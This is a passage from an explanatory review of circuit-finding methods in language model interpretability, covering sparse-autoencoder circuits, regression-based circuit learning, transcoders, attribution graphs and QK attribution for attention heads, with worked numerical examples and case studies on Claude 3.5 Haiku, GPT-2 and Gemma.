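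This is good evidence that the feature labels are useful, but it provides little evidence about the connections between features, because SHIFT needs only a list of influential features and ignores those connections.

### Thousands of circuits without chosen tasks

Researchers chose in advance to study verb agreement and biased classifiers. To find behaviours automatically, the team searched a large text corpus for tokens that Pythia-70M predicted correctly and confidently. They grouped the contexts of these tokens by what happened inside the model, for example by how similar their gradients were, and computed a circuit for each group, which produced thousands of circuits.

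Some of these circuits distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. In one group, the model continues a numbered sequence, such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Its circuit includes general features that promote the next number or letter, and narrow ones that recognise, for instance, that an earlier "3" followed the same word. In another group, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One set of features responds to words that "to" can directly follow ("They were excited to"), and another to objects that come before it ("They asked us to"). Marks and colleagues describe only a few such cases and call evaluating these circuits an open problem.

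### What the edges leave open

None of these experiments tests the edges directly. All connections among the nodes kept in the model continue to work, whether or not the graph shows them. Faithfulness and completeness therefore depend only on which nodes are kept, so a graph with the right nodes would get the same scores even if its edges were wrong.

An edge is also only a local estimate of an effect's size near the clean prompt, averaged over the dataset. It doesn't show how the model computes the effect. For example, an edge into an attention feature doesn't show whether the earlier feature changed where a head attended or what it copied. The weight of an edge across an MLP layer can change with the input, which is why Dunefsky and colleagues turned to transcoders.

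The graph also depends on the researcher's choices. Marks and colleagues set the thresholds by hand for each task. In their Gemma-2-2B circuits, they used a node threshold of 0.073 for relative clauses, which kept nodes from the first layer onwards, and 0.5 for prepositional phrases, which kept only one node before layer 13. Someone who saw only the second graph might think that the early layers hardly matter. A different metric or set of prompts could also change the graph.

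Finally, part of the effect passes through error nodes, which have no labels. Marks and colleagues noticed that better SAEs left a smaller share of the effect in these nodes. Any circuit built on a dictionary raises the question of what the errors might hide.

### Circuits from activations alone

Gradient methods need backward passes through the model and a metric for each behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) tried to avoid both. They looked for the attention heads of GPT-2 small that take part in a task, such as completing "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" with "Sam". For comparison, they used prompts with no correct answer, such as the same sentence with the second "Elon" changed to "Andrej".

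They trained a small SAE with 200 features on the heads' outputs for only ten prompts, five of which had an answer. For each head and prompt, they recorded only the most active feature, as a code number. A head's score is the number of its codes that occur only on prompts with an answer, divided by the number that occur on any prompt. If a head produces codes 3, 17 and 42 on prompts with an answer and only code 3 on the others, its score is 2/3. Heads with high scores make up the circuit.

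The whole process usually took less than 15 seconds. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, it identified the heads better than three earlier automated methods in all comparisons but one. For the names task, it selected 40 of the 144 heads. When the other heads received activations from altered prompts, the logit for the correct name was 3.62 higher than for the incorrect one, compared with 3.55 for the full model and 4.11 for the 26 heads that researchers had found by hand. But the method produces only a list of heads, without labeling the codes or showing what information one head passes to another.

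Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, return to connections between features, which they estimate by regression across many prompts. Their method, CircuitLasso, takes as input the activations of SAE features at each layer and the order of the layers. It needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes. If $Z_i$ holds the activations of the features at layer $i$ on all prompts, and $Z_j$ those at a later layer $j$, the method looks for the matrix $A$ that minimises

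$$\lVert Z_j-A^{T}Z_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how well a weighted sum of earlier features predicts each later feature. The second penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the edges of the circuit. Another regression connects the last layer to a target. The result is a single graph for the whole dataset, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt.

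Yin and colleagues compared the accuracy of CircuitLasso with that of gradient methods on small transformers whose true circuits are known. The nodes were parts of the model, not SAE features. Averaged over 17 tasks, CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors, counting both missing and extra edges, and took 16.3 seconds. Edge attribution patching made 2.98 errors in 49.1 seconds with integrated gradients and 3.61 errors in 33.7 seconds without them. CircuitLasso is about as accurate as the better gradient method and three times as fast, but neither is very accurate. In the 16 synthetic tasks, the true circuits have 3.3 edges on average, and CircuitLasso makes about 2.4 errors per task. Most of its errors are missed edges.

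A repeat of the experiment with biographies used SAE features. CircuitLasso selected features seven to eight times faster than SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting them. After retraining, its accuracy at predicting professions was about one percentage point higher in each of three models, including Gemma-2-9B. But the regression predicted the profession from the features of only one layer. Its success shows that this task doesn't require a circuit with connections between layers, and it doesn't test whether such connections are correct.

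Yin and colleagues traced connections between layers in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One connection runs from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They consider it spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

A regression coefficient can be large even when one feature has no effect on another, because it measures how well the first predicts the second. Suppose feature $v$ depends only on a quantity $c$ that the SAE failed to capture, and feature $u$ is active on the same sentences as $c$. The regression gives $u$ a large coefficient, although removing $u$ would leave $v$ unchanged and the gradient of $v$ with respect to $u$, computed through the model's own weights, would be zero. Guo and colleagues proved the same limit of regression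 for activations in general.

The GPT-2 experiment has two further weaknesses. Each layer has 32,768 features, nearly four times the number of sentences, so without the penalty infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well. The penalty favours small total weights, which may not be the weights the model uses. If two earlier features are always active together, we can't tell from the data which of them matters. The regression also uses each feature's average activation over a sentence, which discards word order. It can connect $u$ to $v$ even if $u$ is active only on words after those where $v$ is active, which cannot affect $v$ because GPT-2 processes text from left to right.

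Yin and colleagues use the coefficients to rank possible connections but warn against treating them as causal effects. To confirm a connection, a researcher would still have to change $u$ and see whether $v$ changes.

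## How do transcoders make the effect of one feature on another computable?

Tracing an SAE feature through an MLP layer means following many neurons. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this by training a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layer using only a few active features at a time. They then traced circuits through the transcoder instead of the neurons. Anthropic extended the approach to all the MLP layers of a production model in 2025.

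### Replacing a single MLP layer

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE. Given the input $x$ of an MLP layer, it computes

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a(x)\rVert_1$$

An SAE describes a vector by learning to reconstruct it. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it approximates the computation the layer performs.

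As in an SAE, each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector $d$. The transcoder multiplies $d$ by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Take a feature $i$ in one layer and a feature $j$ in a later layer, both at the same token. The stream from which $j$ takes its input still contains what $i$ added, so the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

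$$a_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

The activation $a_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product, called the virtual weight between the two features, is the same on every prompt. (The rescaling before each layer also affects the contribution, and Anthropic's method deals with it separately.) The total input to $j$ is the sum of activation times virtual weight over all earlier features, plus contributions from the token's embedding, the attention heads and the biases.

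Transcoders let a researcher separate two questions that an attribution between SAE features mixes together. The researcher can compare the virtual weights of the English and Polish surname features, without running the model, to find out whether English surnames could activate a later feature as Polish surnames do. Multiplying each weight by its feature's activation on a given prompt then shows which surname feature mattered on that prompt.

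A transcoder is still nonlinear. Like the river bank neuron, a transcoder feature may become active only when two earlier features are both present. But the ReLU acts once per feature, on a sum whose terms people can label.

Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by each token's embedding also shows how strongly that token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames.

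Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At equal sparsity, the transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as SAEs did, although the team tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. Transcoder features were also about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a rater found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

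Their main case study was a behaviour that other researchers had already explained in terms of neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns more probability to numbers above 37. The team kept only the $k$ transcoder features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts, and compared this with keeping $k$ neurons of the same layer. Below 24 units, the features preserved more of the behaviour. Adding the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. The three features that varied most were each active for a range of years and promoted the years after that range.

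A second kind of test examines the connections more directly. The researchers picked a feature of GPT-2 small at random and tried to work out its meaning from its inputs, without reading any text on which it was active. One such feature received strong contributions from features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it was active on semicolons in academic citations, and examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" confirmed this. In this case, at least, the connections were enough to identify an unlabeled feature.

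### Features that write to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a model at once with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input from the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

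Here $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

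In the second term, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. Since tanh levels off at 1, increasing the activation of an already strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features, whereas the penalty of a standard SAE also shrinks large activations.

A CLT lets features write to many layers because models often repeat the same operation across layers. In many transformers, the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a piece of information for it to remain noticeable. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with per-layer transcoders had a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced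 the chain with features in layer 1. In a comparison of the two types, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

A shorter path may also omit steps that the original model performs. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. If it occurs in the original model, the CLT produces the same result through a different mechanism.

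CLTs also take more compute to train, because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every later layer. With the same number of features, a CLT for a model with $L$ layers has about $L/2$ times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version.

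The extra weights seem to be worth having. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues compared the types on GPT-2 by how much of the influence on the output they could trace to the prompt's tokens instead of to unexplained errors. CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of weights, though not dramatically better. The team also tried adding a direct linear connection from a per-layer transcoder's input to its output, which carries information across layers with fewer weights than a CLT. This reduced the reconstruction error but usually didn't make the GPT-2 graphs more complete.

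### From a replacement model to a local one

Replacing every MLP layer's output with the CLT's estimate of it gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The figures below are for the largest CLT for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
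| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The team had selected prompts on which the original model was right but gave the correct token a probability below 80%. This removed most of the easy cases, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, small errors in one layer change the input to the next, where the CLT receives activations unlike those it was trained on, and the errors can build up.

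A model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the general one in three ways:

- At each layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's estimate. This term is a constant.
- They record the attention patterns of the original model on the prompt and keep them fixed.
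- They do the same for the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the stream before each layer to control its size.

The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT is good. Even if every feature were switched off, the error terms would supply the whole of each MLP output and the match would still be exact. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the MLP outputs comes from the features rather than the error terms. It also depends on whether the two models would respond to a change in the same way, which requires separate tests.

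### Computing an edge

In the local replacement model, the only remaining nonlinearities are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature's output and another's input consists of adding and of multiplying by constants. The attribution from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, which is the weight of the edge between them, is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\,\ell})^{T}J_{\ell}\,e_t$$

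where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ is the sum of all linear paths that lead from layer $\ell$ at the source's token to the target. At each step, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector as it is, or goes through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector by its OV matrix and by the share of attention that it gives to the token it copies from.

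No path goes through another feature, so if $s$ activates a third feature that activates $t$, the graph has one edge from $s$ to the third feature and another from the third feature to $t$.

The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input, $h_t$, before the threshold:

$$h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

This is because $h_t$ is the dot product of $e_t$ with the residual stream, and the stream is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have written to it: token embeddings, feature outputs, error terms, and copies of these that attention heads have brought from other tokens. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, and each of those is one edge. (For embeddings and errors, $a_s$ is 1.)

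For an example with three nodes, suppose that feature $t$ has a threshold of 1 and only two inputs, features $p$ and $q$.

Feature $p$ is at the same token as $t$ and has an activation of 2. It writes to two layers before $t$, and its decoder vectors for those layers have dot products of 0.5 and 0.2 with $e_t$. Its weight is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and its edge to $t$ is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

Feature $q$ has an activation of 3 at an earlier token. One attention head connects it to $t$. The head gives the earlier token 0.5 of its attention, and the decoder vector of $q$, multiplied by the head's OV matrix, has a dot product of 0.4 with $e_t$. The weight from $q$ to $t$ is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the edge is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

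The input to $t$ is 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0. This is above the threshold, so $t$ activates at 2.0, and 70% of that comes from $p$.

On another prompt, $p$ might have an activation of 1 and the head might give the earlier token only 0.1 of its attention. The weight of $p$ is still 0.7, but that of $q$ falls to 0.04, because the weight of a path through attention depends on where the head attends. The edges are now 0.7 and 0.12, which add up to 0.82, so $t$ is inactive. Only the part of a connection that stays in the residual stream has the same weight on every prompt.

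An edge gives a feature's exact share of the target's input, which can differ from the effect of removing the feature. On the first prompt, removing $q$ lowers the activation of $t$ from 2.0 to 1.4, which matches its edge of 0.6. Removing $p$, whose edge is 1.4, leaves an input of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation of $t$ falls by the full 2.0.

One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards from the output stops when it reaches one. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so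 researchers have to prune it and group similar features before they can interpret it.

### How the 18-layer model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym.

In the graph, three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote last-token features for saying that word's first letter in the right position. For "Analytics", these are features for saying an A in second position. They feed features for outputs that begin with "DA", which feed a feature for "DAG". The edges from the words to the letter features pass through the OV circuits of attention heads, and the MLP layers at the last token amplify what the heads copied. Each word also has a weaker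 connection to the output that doesn't pass through any other feature.

Other features that are active because the text is in the middle of an acronym, or because an acronym has just begun with N, also raise the score of "DAG". This may be how the model accounts for the N already in the prompt. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which a graph with fixed attention patterns can't show.

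A list of the active features would have included all these items, but not their order. According to the graph, for example, "Analytics" affects the output mostly through the "DA" features. When the researchers reversed the activations of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features in the original model, the "DA" features became weaker, as expected from the graph.

### Finding Texas between Dallas and Austin

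The difference matters more when a model could have reached the same answer in two ways. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. Or Dallas and Austin might have appeared together so often in its training data that it skips the middle step.

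The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

To check the two-step route in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features became weaker, while the features that promote the name of a capital hardly changed. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features while the model processed the Dallas prompt, and added the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". It also gave suitable answers for some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to add the new features at greater strength.

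Two other cases concern concepts that aren't in the prompt. In one, the first line of a rhyming couplet ended with "grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word, but only when the researchers did so at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

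In the other case, the model was given a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and had to say which other symptom to check for. It answered visual disturbances. In the graph, features for pregnancy and, to a lesser extent, blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. These activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. With the preeclampsia features suppressed, the model answered decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder problems it had also represented.

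These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the published diagrams cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Features that are missing because something suppressed them

A graph contains only the features that are active on the prompt. Most of the millions of inactive features have nothing to do with the answer, but some would have been active if another feature hadn't suppressed them, and that suppression may be the reason for the answer.

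Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. He is not a known athlete, and the model apologised and said it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this response. They received direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, which suggests that declining is the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names added to that input.

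Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". The researchers suspected that features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. The ordinary graph for "Basketball" would not show this. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +2 from the conversation features on both prompts. On the Batkin prompt, it also receives +1 from the unfamiliar name, for a total of 3. On the Jordan prompt, it also receives −3 from features for a known person, for a total of −1. The feature is then inactive and has no node, so the graph also omits the −3 edge that explains why the model didn't decline.

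The researchers found the suppression by comparing the two prompts. They took the "can't answer" features that were active for Batkin, confirmed that these were inactive or weaker for Jordan, and computed their incoming edges on the Jordan prompt anyway. Features for known people and known answers had negative edges to the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strengthened the known-person and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

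The same circuit may explain one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, presumably because the model recognised Karpathy's name, though they were weaker than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of these features was active and the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

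Not every test came out as expected. Activating the features for unfamiliar names on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline to answer, and many effects appeared only when Lindsey and colleagues changed features far beyond their normal range. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Comparing prompts works when a researcher already has an idea of what the model might have done instead. This sacrifices one of the method's main attractions, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones become active, which requires no second prompt. Later in 2025, the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues still listed how to identify important suppressive edges as an open question.

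### Open tools and use by developers

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Claude's weights, but they can apply the method to open models. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, a library that supports Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B and works with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The research group EleutherAI released a similar library, Attribute. The website Neuronpedia lets people create graphs without running a model themselves, and users had created over 7,000 by the time of the joint review. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduces a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them.

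Replications on these smaller models have reproduced some of the original findings. Gemma-2-2B also activates Texas features before it predicts "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skips this step. But a study of GPT-2 by the company Goodfire shows how much the explanation can depend on the dictionary. Its researchers used a CLT to study how the model predicts the end year of a war that began in 1711. Many features were active only for a narrow range of start years, such as those ending in a number near 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Earlier researchers who studied the model's neurons had described the computation differently. The joint review attributes the features' narrowness to the training of transcoders, which rewards sparse features.

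Among developers' own documents, Anthropic's two papers of March 2025 give the fullest account of the method. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, including transcoders for every layer and CLTs. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* cites the work of Anthropic and of Dunefsky and colleagues as reasons for the release. Outside researchers can now study larger open models with these dictionaries instead of paying to train their own. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

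Three papers from 2026 apply the method beyond text prediction. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses per-layer transcoders and the same edge formula for models that process images and text together, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* builds a local replacement model for each prompt to study how AI agents handle memory. *DifFRACT* applies transcoders and local replacement models to image generators. As generation proceeds in the three generators it covers, attribution shifts from the part of the model that processes the text prompt to the part that processes the image, although in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the shift is only half complete late in the process.

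## How do features interact through attention?

An attribution graph shows what attention heads copied from one token to another, but not why they attended to the token they copied from, because attention patterns are held fixed in the graph. This hardly matters on some prompts, but the graph explains very little when choosing where to attend is the main part of the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues pointed out this gap when they introduced the graphs. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) returned to two prompts on which the graphs had failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" token to the output "Sally", so the model evidently copied the name from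 there. But the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options. A model that had guessed B could produce the same edge. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised B as the right option, because it leaves out the QK circuits, which contain that information.

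### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head gives each pair of tokens a score. The token that attends is the query and the token it may attend to is the key. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are their residual stream vectors, the score is $x_q^{T}W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $W_{QK}=W_Q^{T}W_K$. This function is bilinear: with the key held fixed it is linear in the query, and the other way round. If SAEs describe both vectors as sums of features,

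$$x_q=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\varepsilon_q,\qquad x_k=b+\sum_j g_j\,d_j+\varepsilon_k$$

then the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_q^{T}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_i\sum_j f_i\,g_j\,\big(d_i^{T}W_{QK}\,d_j\big)+\text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of the features at the query and the key. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used the formula for GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

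In a longer version of the first prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends after the second "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". Suppose two features are active at the query "Mary" and two at the key "Sue", with invented activations given in brackets.

| | Key: token after "Mary" (1.5) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
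| Query: name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.15 | 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

The last factor in each product is the fixed weight $d_i^{T}W_{QK}\,d_j$. The terms add up to a score of 3.65, ignoring biases and errors. Most of the score comes from two separate matches. The query feature for "Mary" matches the key feature for the token that followed "Mary" before, and the query feature for the name of an aunt matches the key feature for the name of an aunt. Kamath and colleagues found these two interactions on the real prompt, with only weak cross terms. If the heads matched on only one property, one row of the table would be a multiple of the other. Kamath and colleagues also found several other interactions, including a general tendency of these heads to attend to names.

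Real tables are much larger. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, which makes 2.1 million terms per head. Researchers therefore sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

Even a complete list of terms doesn't determine the attention pattern, because the softmax makes each position's share of attention depend on the scores at all the other positions. If "Sue" has a score of 3.65 and the only other position has a score of 1.65, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third position that also scores 3.65 reduces that share to 47%, although none of the terms for "Sue" has changed. A term that is equally large at every position raises all the scores equally and has no effect on the pattern, however high it ranks in the list.

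To explain why a head attended to one token, we may need to know why it ignored the others. QK attributions provide the scores at every position, including negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important terms. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make $W_{QK}$ depend on the positions of the two tokens, so part of the score reflects position rather than the features.

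### Assigning an edge to heads

To use QK attributions, a researcher must first know which heads carried the edge. This is hard to work out from a transcoder graph, including one built with cross-layer transcoders. Information can pass between two features several layers apart through one head, through a chain of heads in successive layers, or through many chains at once, and the edge is the sum over all of them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, five intermediate layers allow $13^5$, or about 370,000, paths, since at each layer the information can go through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream.

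Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of ensuring that no edge passes through more than one head in a row:

- Multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers in roughly the way that transcoders replace MLP layers.
- SAEs on the output of each attention layer, whose features become extra nodes alongside the transcoder features.
- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, with edges only between adjacent layers.

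They chose the residual stream SAEs because, with the other two methods, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. But without transcoders, the edges through MLP layers are gradients again, so they may hold only near the prompt being studied.

An edge between features in adjacent layers is then the sum of a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP layer and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is itself a sum over heads, and the contribution of head $h$, called its head loading, is

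$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{T}\,O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\,A^{h}_{ts}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their directions, $O_hV_h$ the head's OV matrix, and $A^h_{ts}$ the share of attention that the target's token gives to the source's token. Suppose both activations are 1. A head with an OV term of 0.5 and an attention share of 0.8 has a loading of 0.4, while a head with an OV term of 0.6 and a share of 0.05 has a loading of 0.03. To explain this edge, one would look at the QK attributions of the first head.

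The interaction between two features is often spread across several attention heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* that dozens of attention components can influence a single edge in a transcoder graph. To address this, they train the model further until its heads use very few connections between tokens, which leaves fewer heads to examine for each edge.

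### What the heads were looking for

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that attention heads work in two steps. At the first mention, some heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from features for first names at the query and features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key. These heads add to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt", which marks it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and so copy "Sally".

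Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key, only in the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is direct evidence about why the heads attended, since the edit didn't change what they would copy. However, the researchers had to edit between 3 and 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later head takes over. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads supports this, since they then needed to edit fewer than half as many. They didn't study the effect of position, which must matter when a text mentions several aunts.

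The model's answer to the multiple-choice question depends on "correct answer" features, which are active on the tokens of option B. The heads that copy the letter tend to attend to such features in any context, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened these features at B and added them at A or C to check that they steer the choice.

This explains how the model found the option it had marked as correct, which leaves the narrower question of how it marked that option earlier in the model. The graph suggests that features for 1945 as the end of the war combine with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, and the researchers could not trace the mechanism further.

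QK attributions also helped explain how the model answers a question about opposites. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). The earlier graph had shown "small" features activating "large" features, but not why. A limited set of heads carries these edges. Suppressing the "opposite" features at the query made the model output French synonyms of "petit", such as "faible", instead. Suppressing features for adjectives at the key had a similar but weaker effect.

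The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it does this by recalling the color of bananas and comparing it with the one in the question. In both cases, features at "banana" sent strong input to the color word, and these features didn't differ in any way that would explain the two answers, but the input passed through different attention heads. One set, which the researchers call concordance heads, attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and its OV circuits produce a feature for plausible properties. Another set, the discordance heads, attends when they don't fit and produces a feature for discordant statements. A graph without the heads would have shown similar inputs leading to opposite answers.

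When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No", perhaps because several concordance heads must each detect that some aspect of a statement is correct, while one discordance head is enough to produce a "No".

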